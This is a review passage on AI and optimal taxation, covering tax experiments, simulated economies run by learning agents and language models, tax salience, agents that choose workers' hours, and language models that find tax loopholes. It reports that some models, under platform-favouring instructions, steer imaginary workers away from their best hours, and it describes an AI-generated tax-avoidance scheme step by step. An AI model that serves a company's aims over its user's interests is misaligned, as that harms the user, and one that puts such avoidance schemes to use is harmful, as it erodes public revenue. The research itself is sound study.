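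The algorithm also assumes that one person's tax doesn't affect anyone else's choice. If a council taxes one barber £1 and the barber next door £2, customers will move to the first, and the experiment will exaggerate how much a lower tax increases the number of haircuts. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover* (2026) simulates a market where only some firms receive a subsidy of 5 per unit. With two firms and the same demand and average costs, standard theory gives the following outputs.

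| Who gets the subsidy | First firm's output | Second firm's output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Only the first | 30 | 25 |
| Both | 28.3 | 28.3 |

Comparing the two firms in the middle row suggests that the subsidy adds 5 units. Giving it to both firms adds only 1.7 units each, because part of the first firm's gain came from its rival.

People who face the algorithm repeatedly also have a reason to understate what they would pay, which is the ratchet effect again with an algorithm in place of the government. Suppose a commuter would pay up to £2 for a trip and the tax is £1. If she doesn't travel today, she loses £1 of benefit, but if the algorithm then charges her 50p for each of her next ten trips, she saves £5.

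Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, studied a leader who sets incentives for one person while learning that person's hidden type from noisy observations of their choices. If the person always makes the choice that is best for them at the moment, the leader's regret, or total loss from not knowing the type, can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is about 14 for a million rounds. If the person can keep distorting their choices to mislead the leader, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round never disappears. Such manipulation is a serious problem mainly when the algorithm sets a rate for each person or for a small group that can coordinate, such as the firms in one industry, because a single taxpayer has almost no influence on a tax that everyone pays.

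### Charging neighbours different rates

A provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo, working with Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel, randomly gave 38,028 property owners either the usual tax rate or a cut of 17%, 33% or 50%. Their paper, *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates* (2024), found that cutting the usual rate by about a third would raise the most revenue, because more people would pay. That cut would help both owners and the treasury, so a planner could recommend it without welfare weights.

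The revenue-maximising rate also depended on enforcement. Bergeron and colleagues estimated that adding an enforcement warning to the tax letters would raise it by about 40%. An algorithm that had learned the rate before the warnings began would have to learn it again.

This experiment was easier to defend because nobody paid more than the usual rate. An algorithm that explores freely might charge one ferry passenger £1 and the next £3. This violates horizontal equity, and the difference isn't even based on a tag like height. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (2025) describes a similar conflict between the welfare of the first person to try an option and the value of what others learn from it.

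The planner could compensate people who are charged more in an experiment. If it normally charges £1 and wants to test £3 on a few eligible passengers, it can give each of them £2 whether or not they travel. Those who buy a ticket still pay £1 overall. Those who no longer travel because of the higher price keep the £2, which is at least as much as the benefit they give up. If there are no income effects, the payment doesn't change anyone's decision, so the planner still learns demand at £3. The planner can afford this for 1% of passengers, but it needs a list of who is eligible, or people will turn up just for the £2.

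The law may still require a good reason for treating similar people differently. Finland's parliament passed a special act in 2016 to let the state pay a basic income to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, who kept it if they found work. Since 2003, France's constitution has allowed laws to include experiments with a limited purpose and duration. In the EU, a program that drew a separate rate for each taxpayer might also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Experiments are probably easier to justify for subsidies than for income tax. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues suggest using their method for mosquito nets, student aid and electricity connections.

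A government could introduce a tax reform region by region, in random order. Neighbours would then mostly face the same rate, and every region would eventually get the reform. Suppose the reform cuts the share of extra income that people keep by a tenth. If incomes grow by 1% in the first regions and 3% in regions that don't have it yet, the elasticity is about 0.2. Such a trial can last for years, so it can capture slower responses. It also captures spillovers between people in the same region.

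But comparing regions is much less informative than comparing individuals. Suppose a million taxpayers live in 40 equal regions, and 1% of the variation in their behaviour is common to everyone in a region. Comparing the regions is then about as informative as an experiment that assigns tax rates to 4,000 people individually. Some taxpayers will also move to regions with lower taxes, which they couldn't do after a national reform, and people in regions still waiting for the reform may respond before it arrives. The law can be an obstacle here too, since the American constitution requires federal excises to be uniform throughout the country.

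A planner that kept each region's tax rate fixed for five years could try only a few rates in a generation. That is far too few for Exp3, but it may be enough to estimate the elasticity around the current rate and use Saez's method to judge whether a small change would help.

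## 2020 to 2026: Algorithms that design taxes in simulated economies

Tax experiments on real people are slow, but a computer can test millions of tax schedules on simulated taxpayers. Since 2020, researchers have built small artificial economies in which simulated workers learn how to respond to taxes while a simulated planner learns which taxes to set. This method doesn't require a formula or an estimate of the elasticity, but the taxes it finds suit real people only if the simulated workers behave like them.

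### Two learners at once

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Each worker is scored on her own utility and the planner on social welfare. Computer scientists call this two-level learning because the workers adapt to the tax schedule while the planner adapts the schedule to them.

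Training the planner and the workers together is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Suppose that workers who have adapted to a flat tax at rate t each earn £100 × (1 − t). The tax then raises the most revenue at 50%, when each worker earns £50 and pays £25. If the planner tries 60% before the workers have adapted, they still earn £50 and now pay £30, so the higher rate looks better. Once they adapt, they earn £40 and pay only £24. A planner that learns too fast will keep raising the rate until earnings collapse.

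Learning can also stop altogether. Early in training, the workers don't know how to earn much. If the planner taxes away most of what they earn, working takes effort for almost no reward, so they learn to do nothing. No tax rate then raises any revenue, so the planner can't learn which rates are better.

The best-known attempt to solve these problems is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce developed with a Harvard computer scientist. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, described the first version, and Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, a revised one. In the revised version, training starts with easy conditions:

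1. The workers practise without taxes for 50 million steps, while the cost of effort gradually rises to its full level.
2. The planner introduces taxes under a low cap, which then rises.
3. The planner first picks rates largely at random, so that the workers learn to respond to many different schedules. Only later does it begin to favour the rates that score well.

When the planner began to optimise too early, its taxes failed to improve. Even with these precautions, its score swung widely during early training.

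### A world of wood, stone and houses

In the main version of the AI Economist, four workers move around a grid, collecting wood and stone. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which pays 11.3 coins to the least skilled and 22.2 to the most skilled. Workers can also trade wood and stone. Every action takes effort. A game lasts ten tax years, and each year the planner sets rates for seven income brackets modelled on the American ones, then shares the revenue equally among the workers. Like Mirrlees's planner, it observes income but not skill. With 21 possible rates in each bracket, it can choose from about 1.8 billion schedules.

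The workers learned to specialise without anyone programming them to. Those with low skills gathered materials and sold them to the most skilled worker, who built most of the houses.

To check the method, Zheng and colleagues also ran it in a simpler economy that satisfies the assumptions of Saez's formula. A hundred workers each decide once how much to work, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's earnings. The planner learned nearly the same tax schedule that the formula gives. This is good evidence that two-level learning can find a known optimum.

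In 2020, the planner's score in the grid world was the total number of coins multiplied by an equality index, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. The taxes it learned scored 16% higher than those from Saez's formula. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and reduced the total number of coins by 11%.

### What the 16% gain means

Multiplying coins by equality may look like a neutral compromise, but it implies specific welfare weights. For four workers, the score simplifies to

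2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0 × x₄,

where x₁ is what the poorest worker has and x₄ is what the richest has. Another coin for the richest worker adds nothing, because the rise in inequality exactly cancels the rise in the total. The score also ignores effort, so the planner gains whenever a poor worker earns one more coin, however exhausting the work is.

The 2020 version of Saez's formula used different weights, inversely proportional to income. For example, the four workers might have 100, 200, 300 and 600 coins, with both sets of weights scaled to average 1.

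| | 100 coins | 200 coins | 300 coins | 600 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the planner's score | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Weight in the Saez formula | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With a Pareto parameter of 2 and an elasticity of 1, the different weight on the richest worker would by itself lower the formula's top rate from 33% to 25%. The formula therefore maximised a different objective from the score used to judge it, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledged.

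The elasticity was also a problem. In 2020, the researchers estimated it from the simulated incomes with a standard regression. In 2022, they tried many values in the formula and kept the one that produced the highest welfare. For the four-worker world, that value was about 3, while a regression gave 0.87. If the Pareto parameter is 2 and top earners get no welfare weight, the formula gives a top rate of 36% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 14% with an elasticity of 3.

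The gap comes largely from trade. When the tax on the top builder rises, she buys less wood and stone, so their prices fall and the gatherers earn less, even though their own tax rates haven't changed. Saez's formula leaves out these losses, and using an exaggerated elasticity is a crude way to account for them.

The gain over the tuned formula on the same score was 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. Zheng and colleagues used a second score, which adds up utilities with weights inversely proportional to income and so is closer to what the formula maximises. The gain on that score was 8% with four workers and 2% with ten.

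Having so few workers may also make the learned taxes look better than they are, because a planner can exploit the gaps between workers' incomes, as in Heathcote and Tsujiyama's test with ten types. The AI Economist's four-worker schedule has its highest rates between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on either side, an odd shape that might come partly from exploiting such gaps. But incomes in the grid world vary from year to year, which would make the gaps harder to exploit. Running the same comparison with thousands of workers would show how much of the advantage remains.

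The AI Economist therefore outperformed a formula in a simulated economy that violates the formula's assumptions. This is an achievement, because nobody has derived the best taxes for that economy. But economists have adjusted Saez's formula for cases where one person's work affects another's income, such as bargaining over pay, and a version adjusted for trade would have been a stronger baseline.

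### Income shifting and human players

Some of the simulated workers learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Suppose the tax rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20% on the rest. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in total. If she earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second, she pays 70. This works only where marginal rates fall as income rises, as they did in parts of both the learned schedule and Saez's. Zheng and colleagues saw no such shifting under American rates, which rise with income. The learned taxes still raised more revenue than the others.

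In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people recruited online, who played five-minute games in groups of four. They paid the players according to how well they did. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't find an interface that people could use, and they made building the only action that took effort. They also divided the income thresholds by three because people produced less than the software did.

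In the first batch of games, the learned schedule scored about as well as Saez's formula on coins times equality, so the 16% advantage disappeared. One possible reason is that without trade, the formula no longer left out the gatherers' losses. In a second batch, which the researchers judged on income-weighted welfare, the learned schedule beat Saez's formula, American tax rates and no taxes.

The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 games because players had produced fewer than 1,000 coins. Some players had lost their connection or never moved. But a bad tax can also reduce output, so this rule might have removed games in which a tax schedule failed badly. Some players also used their houses to block others from wood and stone, or trapped them in corners, which the software had not done.

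### A hundred workers played by a language model

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, replaced the trained workers with a small language model of 8 billion parameters. It plays 100 workers whose skills are based on American census data. Each worker has an invented biography and chooses how many hours to work each week. One is a 32-year-old founder for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". The same model also plays the planner, which adjusts the rates in the seven American tax brackets. During the simulation, the program adds past results to the model's instructions instead of retraining it, and the model uses those results to choose its next move.

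The planner again did badly when it changed taxes too often. It reached 62% of the best possible welfare when it could change them every eight steps, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps for the workers to adapt. A simulation with a stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 98%.

In Karten and colleagues' results, the language model's taxes did worse than the schedules they attribute to Saez's approach, although they claim in their abstract an improvement in welfare "relative to Saez solutions". With seven brackets, the language model's taxes scored 93% higher than American rates, while the schedule attributed to his approach scored 114% higher. They found that schedule by trying small changes to the language model's taxes and keeping the best result, without using Saez's formula. Such a search can hardly do worse than its starting point. In a simpler test with three brackets, they did use the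 formula, again starting from the language model's taxes, and the resulting schedule again did better than those taxes.

The language model seems to have found a good starting point, which a conventional search then improved. Karten and colleagues argue that the formula could not have found the best taxes without this start. But a program might also reach those taxes by applying the formula repeatedly, starting from American rates, and the researchers don't report whether this would have worked.

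Neither percentage is a good measure of how much better off people would be, because welfare here is a sum of utilities, and its percentage change depends on where the utility scale starts. A rise from 10 to 19.3 is 93%, but if the scale started 90 points lower, the same improvement would be a rise from 100 to 109.3, or about 9%. Measured in consumption, Heathcote and Tsujiyama's best schedule was only about 2% better than the current American system.

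Workers in the seven-bracket simulation also lose utility if they are dissatisfied with their taxes. Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that a schedule one bracket away from what a worker wants halves her utility, which means that removing the penalty doubles her utility. Much of the 93% may therefore come from matching the tax preferences of invented characters.

The welfare score is also flawed because it divides each worker's utility by her current pre-tax income. Someone with a utility of 10 who earns $1,000 contributes 0.010 to the score. If a new tax makes her earn $500 and lowers her utility to 8, she contributes 0.016, so the planner scores higher for making her worse off. Using a fixed weight for each skill level would avoid this.

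In another version, the workers elect the planner. With three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, a new planner won almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's taxes. These results resemble the theoretical problems of majority voting, but the language model was probably trained on text about majority rule and might be imitating it. Koster and colleagues, by contrast, had real people vote on their rule.

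### Simulated households and rival governments

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, used language models to play 50 households and a government over 120 simulated months. Each month, every household read about its job, savings, prices and taxes, then decided how willing it was to work and how much to spend. The government's taxes eventually scored higher on equality times average wealth than American rates or Saez's formula. But the researchers only told the government model to set the taxes it considered "best for society", so the model had to choose the objective as well as the rates.

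The comparison with Saez is doubtful because the general formula in the paper's appendix isn't his. For someone with a typical middle income, doubling the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 could raise the marginal rate in the printed formula from 75% to 100%, whereas a higher elasticity always lowers the rate in Saez's formula. If the program used the printed formula, Wang and colleagues outperformed an incorrect version of Saez's.

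Wang and colleagues' simulated economy was also least productive without taxes, and its unemployment rate then exceeded 10%, compared with 2% to 5% under the other systems. In the AI Economist's simulation, the untaxed economy produced the most. Wang and colleagues regard their result as a sign that their simulation is realistic. It might reflect the way wages in the simulation rise when households spend more, or how the language model simulates people's behavior in unequal societies. Until planners know which, they can't tell whether real taxes would have the same effect.

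TaxAI, a 2023 simulator, has one government and many households, which learn by trial and error. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied several governments that compete for capital, which flows towards places with below-average capital taxes. They compared their learning method with three others. With two governments, their method produced 4.1% higher output and about 5% lower inequality than one of the three. With five governments, it produced the least inequality of the four methods but also the lowest output.

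Guo and colleagues didn't compare the learned taxes with an optimal-tax formula, so their results rank learning methods rather than tax policies. The methods also produced very different taxes. With two governments, they set the main income-tax parameter, which can range from 0% to 100%, at 4%, 8%, 39% and 41%, although average output differed by only about 4%. At most one or two of these settings can be close to the best. Repeated runs of the AI Economist gave much more consistent tax schedules.

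### Searching for a carbon tax in a standard model

A planner can use machine learning to search for taxes without having simulated people learn by trial and error. Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules*, started from a standard economic model with 12 generations alive at once. Equations describe how people save, how firms respond to a carbon tax, and how much damage warming does. The search has three steps:

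1. A neural network solves the model for a whole range of tax rules at once, by treating the numbers that define a rule as extra inputs.
2. The program simulates a small number of these rules and fits a smooth curve to the resulting welfare with Gaussian process regression, the method Kasy used for health insurance.
3. It searches that curve for the best rule.

This avoids the instability of two-level learning, because the program works out how people respond to each rule before it compares the rules. It also takes little computation. Scheidegger (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* that a search that would otherwise require solving the full model thousands of times becomes a small optimisation problem. The carbon-tax search took hours on a laptop.

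Kübler and colleagues considered only simple rules. A tax that rises in proportion to cumulative emissions increased welfare by the equivalent of 1.6% of consumption, but the first generations lost up to 5%. When they required that no generation lose, and let the government choose how to share the revenue between age groups, the best rule set much lower taxes and the gain fell to 0.42%. Letting the tax also depend on the carbon intensity of production and the risk of a climate tipping point increased the gain only to 0.45%. These numbers depend on uncertain estimates of climate damage, but another economist can change one equation and see how the best rule changes, which is much harder when a language model simulates the people in the economy.

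### Do simulated taxpayers respond like real ones?

In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a planner can't safely predict the effects of a new policy from patterns in old data, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids it, since the simulated workers adapt to every new tax. This addresses part of Lucas's argument, which also requires a model to be right about whatever stays the same when taxes change, such as people's tastes and skills. Zheng and colleagues chose the simulated workers' tastes and skills themselves.

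The researchers adjusted the workers' tastes and costs of effort until simulated incomes roughly matched American ones. But matching incomes doesn't show how strongly people respond to taxes. Suppose a man earns £40,000 under a 30% tax. A program can reproduce that income equally well with an elasticity of 0.25 or 1 by giving him a different level of skill in each case. If the tax rises to 50%, his income falls to about £36,800 in the first case and £28,600 in the second.

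The grid world's elasticity of 0.87 is well above the 0.2 to 0.5 that Kleven and co-authors found in Denmark. With a Pareto parameter of 2 and no weight on top earners, the Danish range implies a top rate of 50% to 71%, compared with 36% for the simulated workers.

Karten and colleagues matched their workers' skills to census data, but didn't check their responses against those of real taxpayers. The program also gives each worker feedback on whether her last change in hours raised her utility, and on which way to move next. In the version without dissatisfaction, her response to a tax therefore comes mainly from the utility function the researchers wrote. TaxAgent's households answer more freely, so their responses depend more on what the language model learned from text. That text includes many opinions about taxes, which may be a poor guide to how many hours people work.

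A better test would put the simulated workers through a reform that real people have experienced, and compare the simulated elasticity with the real one. The reform should be absent from the language model's training data, because a model trained on the Danish studies could produce an elasticity of 0.2 without responding to taxes the way Danish workers do. The researchers should also vary the wording of the instructions, because an elasticity that changes when "taxes" becomes "contributions" would be of little use for setting a rate. A stronger language model might search for taxes more effectively, but that wouldn't by itself make the workers more realistic.

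### Ruling out bad taxes

Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready to be used as policy. There is still a good case for using simulations to find flaws in a proposed tax before it harms real people, since running them takes only computing time. The simulated workers found the income-shifting loophole without being told about it, and anyone can confirm it with a few lines of arithmetic. Kübler and colleagues' model also showed that a carbon tax with large total benefits could leave the first generations worse off, which might make it impossible to pass.

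A tax that passes such a test may still have loopholes, since real accountants have more options than four simulated workers on a grid. A good tax can also fail if the simulated workers respond too strongly to it. A top rate of 60% would then look disastrous even if real people would hardly change how much they work. A planner should therefore reject a design only after finding out why it failed and checking that the same thing could happen outside the simulation. If this left two or three candidates, a government could compare them in a regional trial within a few years.

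## 2026: Taxpayers who hand their choices to AI agents

Saez's formula counts a taxpayer's response to a tax as a loss to the government but not to her. In the earlier example, a higher marginal rate led people on about £50,000 to earn £208 less. Each of them gave up roughly £125 of take-home pay, but also avoided work that was almost exactly that unpleasant. Economists call this the envelope condition. If earning another pound costs someone v′(z) in effort, a small change dz in her income changes her well-being by

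(1 − T′(z) − v′(z)) dz,

and the bracket is zero when she has chosen the best income for herself. It isn't zero if she misreads the tax, or if software chooses for her with some other aim.

### When people misread their taxes

In 2004 Jeffrey Liebman and Richard Zeckhauser described a mistake they called ironing, in which people treat their average tax rate as if it were their marginal rate. Under the schedule with a £10,000 allowance and a 20% rate, someone on £20,000 pays £2,000. If she irons, she thinks she would keep 90p of another pound, when she would keep 80p. With an elasticity of 0.25, she earns about £580 more than she would if she understood the schedule. She earns her last pound with effort she values at 90p, but keeps only 80p of it. The extra £580 of earnings leaves her about £29 worse off, while the government gains £116 in tax. If a tax rise made her earn £1 less, she would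 be 10p better off, a gain that Saez's formula leaves out.

Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring “Schmeduling”*, paid Americans to forecast the federal income tax accurately and estimated that 43% of them “iron”, meaning they treat their average tax rate as their marginal rate. They found no sign that people apply their marginal rate to their whole income, another mistake that Liebman and Zeckhauser had suggested. On average, people thought the tax schedule was flatter than it is.

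People also overlook taxes they know about. American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft reported in 2009 that when a grocery store added tags showing some products' prices with tax, sales of those products fell by about 8%, although customers paid the same as before. Most customers knew the tax rate when asked. Economists call the visibility of a tax its salience.

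Low salience reduces deadweight loss. Suppose the barbers' customers take only half of the £2 tax into account, so they behave as if a haircut cost £11. They buy 90 haircuts instead of 80, the council collects £180 instead of £160, and the deadweight loss is £5 instead of £20. But ten customers pay £12 for a haircut that is worth less than that to them. If m is the share of the tax that customers notice, the loss is proportional to m²t². Emmanuel Farhi and Xavier Gabaix showed in 2020 that the inverse-elasticity rule then becomes

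t/q = θ/(m² × e).

With θ at 0.1, the optimal tax on restaurant meals with an elasticity of 2 rises from 5% to 20% if every diner notices half of the tax. If instead half the diners notice the whole tax and the rest notice none, the average of m² is a half, and the optimal tax is 10%.

### What an honest tax costs

These formulas give a planner a reason to hide taxes. Craig and Sher (2026), in *Tax Salience*, studied what it costs to be honest instead. Their model has a flat income tax that pays for an equal grant, and everyone acts as if the tax rate τ were only sτ. Income then responds to the tax as if the elasticity were

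e × s(1 − τ)/(1 − sτ).

With a true elasticity of 0.5, a 40% tax that people half notice has an effective elasticity of only 0.19.

The two groups who would earn £10,000 and £40,000 without taxes fit this model. In the table, well-being is consumption minus the cost of effort, and the planner maximises the sum of the logarithms of well-being.

| | People notice the whole tax | People notice half of it |
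|---|---|---|
| Best flat rate | 30% | 54% |
| Well-being of poorer group | £10,200 | £13,400 |
| Well-being of richer group | £21,900 | £18,900 |
| Average | £16,000 | £16,200 |

Hiding half the tax barely changes average well-being, but it makes the two groups much more equal. Craig and Sher proved that, in their model, a more visible tax always means less equality when the planner sets the best rate, while average well-being can rise or fall. Visibility raises what they call the price of equality, the average well-being the planner must give up to make people slightly more equal. The planner therefore redistributes less, which also avoids some waste.

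AI agents could make taxes visible whether or not the government wants that. Suppose the rate is 54% and everyone gets an agent that accounts for it. Each person then makes a better choice of income, which is worth about £900 to someone in the richer group and £230 to someone in the poorer one. But people now earn less, so the grant falls by about £2,400 and both groups end up worse off. The best rate falls back to 30%.

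Craig and Sher don't conclude that governments should hide taxes. They treat honesty as a separate moral aim and leave open how much welfare to give up for it. They note that the evidence on inattention comes mostly from shopping, and it is less clear whether people overlook sales taxes when deciding how much to work.

### Schedules that people can't follow

A schedule designed by an algorithm works only if people respond to its actual rates. Under the best schedule for two types, the high type has a marginal rate of zero but an average rate of 17%, so if she mistakes her average rate for her marginal rate, she will earn less than the planner intended. Heathcote and Tsujiyama's most flexible schedule was better than their five-number schedule by only 0.06% of consumption, so a little extra confusion about rates could cancel the advantage.

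Confusion can also bias an algorithm that learns tax rates by experiment. If people don't understand a tax, they respond to it weakly, so the algorithm will estimate a low elasticity and raise the rate. It could favour confusing taxes even if nobody designed it to deceive people.

Software could instead help people deal with complicated taxes. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, a website with instructions and evidence for appealing their property tax. Half also got an AI chatbot, and 78% of those used it. The chatbot raised the share who filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The increase was smaller among disadvantaged households, so this kind of help may widen the gap in people's ability to use the tax system. The website already gave everyone the relevant facts, and the researchers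 think the chatbot mainly helped people judge what to do with them.

### An agent with a hidden rule

The chatbot in Texas only gave advice, but an agent that chooses a delivery driver's shifts determines her income. The company that supplies the agent may want her to work more than she would like. Zhang, Xu and Chen study this problem in *Welfare-Opaque Income*. As in Mirrlees's model, the tax office sees what the driver earns but not her ability. It also doesn't see the rule the agent follows.

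The execution wedge is what the driver keeps of her last pound minus the least she would accept for the effort of earning it. Suppose she keeps 70p. If she would need at least 90p for the effort, the wedge is −20p. The agent is making her work too much, and she would gain 20p by earning £1 less. If she would accept 50p, the wedge is +20p. The agent is giving her too little work, and she would lose 20p by earning £1 less. Someone who irons also has a negative wedge, because she works too much.

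The tax records can be identical in both cases. Suppose a town has two workers, one who can earn £10 an hour and one who can earn £20, and agents choose incomes of £400 and £600 for them. The tax office can't tell which worker has which income. If a tax rise reduces the £400 income by £10, the worker who earns it is spared an hour of work if they are the slower one, but only half an hour if they are the faster one. The paper's first proof uses a swap like this to change the effect on welfare while keeping the distribution of incomes and the elasticity the same. A second proof keeps the agents' behaviour fixed and changes what people really want. Even the welfare weights can then be the same in two economies where a reform has different effects.

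The correction to Saez's formula is simple. When someone earns £1 less, the government loses T′, and society also loses χ, which is her wedge multiplied by her welfare weight. Replacing T′ with T′ + χ in the part of the derivation about lost revenue gives

T′(z) = (1 − ḡ(z) − α(z) × e × χ(z)) / (1 − ḡ(z) + α(z) × e).

The earlier example had an average weight of 0.4 above the band, an α of 2 and an elasticity of 0.25.

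| What the agents do | χ | Best marginal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make people work too much | −0.2 | 64% |
| Choose what is best for each person | 0 | 55% |
| Give people too little work | +0.2 | 45% |

A higher tax on overworked people does some good because it reduces their work, but the same tax on people with too little work adds to the harm.

The average wedge isn't enough to calculate the rate, because the formula weights each person's wedge by how much their income responds to the tax. Suppose half the people at some income have a χ of −0.4 and an elasticity of 0.5, while the others have a χ of zero and don't respond. The averages are still −0.2 and 0.25. But everyone who responds is overworked, so the χ in the formula should be −0.4, which gives a best rate of 73%.

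A planner could narrow down the wedge by asking people how many hours they want to work, randomly giving some of them access to an agent, or inspecting records of what agents recommended and what their users did. If this evidence put χ between −0.3 and −0.1 and nothing else changed, the formula would give a rate between 59% and 68%. Companies might change how hard they push workers when taxes change, and the theory doesn't determine whether they would push more or less. If an agent overworks people, letting them override it would usually address this more directly than a tax would.

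### Five AI models choose working hours

The paper also reports 4,500 tests of how AI models choose working hours. In each, a model picked from 27 options between 5 and 70 hours a week for an imaginary worker. The tests covered five wage levels and three tax rates. Each option came with a score equal to take-home pay minus fatigue, with a penalty if pay fell below $400 a week. When told to act as the worker's assistant and maximise the score, the models chose the highest-scoring option in all 450 runs.

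In another 3,600 runs, 720 per model, the instructions also favoured completed work for a platform and described task suggestions, urgent messages and rewards for activity.

| Model | Too many hours | Too few hours | Best option | Average difference in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 711 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 684 | −0.07 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | 635 | −0.70 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | 513 | +1.54 |
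| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 496 | +0.15 |

Some workers' hours changed much more than the averages. GPT-mini added an average of 4.4 hours a week for the two lowest-paid workers, and Qwen added 3.1. GLM mostly cut the hours of the highest-paid worker. If real agents behaved like this, the formula would give higher marginal rates for low earners who use GPT-mini and lower rates for high earners who use GLM. A tax office can't set a separate schedule for each model, and an update to a model could suddenly change its wedge.

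The models were advising imaginary workers, so the study doesn't measure the wedge in any real labour market. A real company might push its agent harder than these instructions did, or users might ignore the advice. The models also had an unusually easy task, because the displayed scores already included the worker's preferences. In a follow-up test, the models' top choice was right in all 89 valid answers when they saw the scores. When they got only the formula for the score, it was right in 26 of 90, and Claude gave 18 of those 26. When they got only the wages, taxes and fatigue, it was right in 3 of 89. An agent with no conflict of interest could therefore still choose badly if it has to guess how its user weighs money against rest.

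### Searching tax law for loopholes

A taxpayer may also want an agent to find legal ways to pay less. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a program that looks for them in company tax. They wrote a selection of American, European and Bermudan rules as code. The program then tried thousands of ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them. Some structures were far more profitable than others. Sales in each country were fixed, so the differences in profit came from tax and the cost of setting up the companies.

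The most profitable structures the program found included the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. An Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the companies that make the sales. The researchers had chosen the rules with this scheme in mind, which made it easier to find than a new loophole would be. They also had a second program learn a rule for identifying avoiders. About one in six of the structures the rule flagged weren't in the avoidance group, so a law based on the rule would also catch some ordinary companies.

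Language models can work from the text of the law without anyone translating it into code. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax schemes. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal of each scheme, but none of the steps. A tax lawyer judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable scheme in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 in 7.

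One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that it is the first such scheme from a language model to be publicly disclosed. An investment fund makes two opposite bets, so one loses as much as the other gains. The taxpayer owns most of the fund when it records the loss. Other investors then put in money, which shrinks her share before the fund records the gain later in the same tax year. If the loss and the gain are both $100, and her share falls from 90% to 10%, she reports a net loss of $80 even though the bets cancelled out. The scheme saves tax overall if the other investors face lower rates than she does.

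The models were poor at spotting schemes that don't work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it would certainly fail, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 20 of them as possibly viable. A person would therefore have to check every suggestion, and American tax lawyers often charge over $1,000 an hour. Newer models are probably better at inventing and checking schemes, which would make the search cheaper for tax offices and tax advisers. The researchers shared all 36 schemes with the IRS but published only five, partly to avoid helping advisers.

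They had originally planned the project, Shelter Check, for people who write tax laws. The system would read a proposed change and warn of unintended consequences before it became law, according to Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* (2023). *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing rules of all kinds this way. In its experiments, models trained in simulated rule systems rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that authorities had closed.

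Legislators can also create more loopholes by using AI. Members of the US House of Representatives have been sending its expert drafters a lot of AI-written text so poor that fixing it may take longer than starting again, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). Mistakes in wording can be expensive, and two of the 36 schemes in Blair-Stanek and colleagues' collection exploited flaws in the text of a single 2017 tax act.

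### Faster avoidance and the top tax rate

The effect on the best tax rate depends on how quickly advisers find loopholes and how quickly the government closes them. Suppose top earners have an elasticity of 0.2 when no loophole is open and 0.6 when one is. Advisers take six years to find a new loophole after the government closes the last one, and the government takes two years to close it. A loophole is then open a quarter of the time, so the average elasticity is 0.3. With a Pareto parameter of 1.5 and no welfare weight on top earners, the top-rate formula gives 69%.

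| Time to find a scheme | Time to close it | Share of time a scheme is open | Average elasticity | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 2 years | 25% | 0.30 | 69% |
| 6 months | 2 years | 80% | 0.52 | 56% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 33% | 0.33 | 67% |

If AI helps only the advisers, the best rate falls by 13 percentage points, even though nobody's willingness to work has changed. If the government also learns to close schemes within three months, most of the fall disappears. Slemrod and Kopczuk's argument for improving the tax base before cutting the rate applies here, but closing a loophole may require a new law, which parliament still has to debate even if software finds the loophole in an hour.

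The elasticities in this example are assumptions. AI could have a smaller effect on the very rich, who can already afford good advisers, than on people just below them who can't. An agent that always does what is best for its user would remove the execution wedge, but would also be the most likely to find her a tax shelter.
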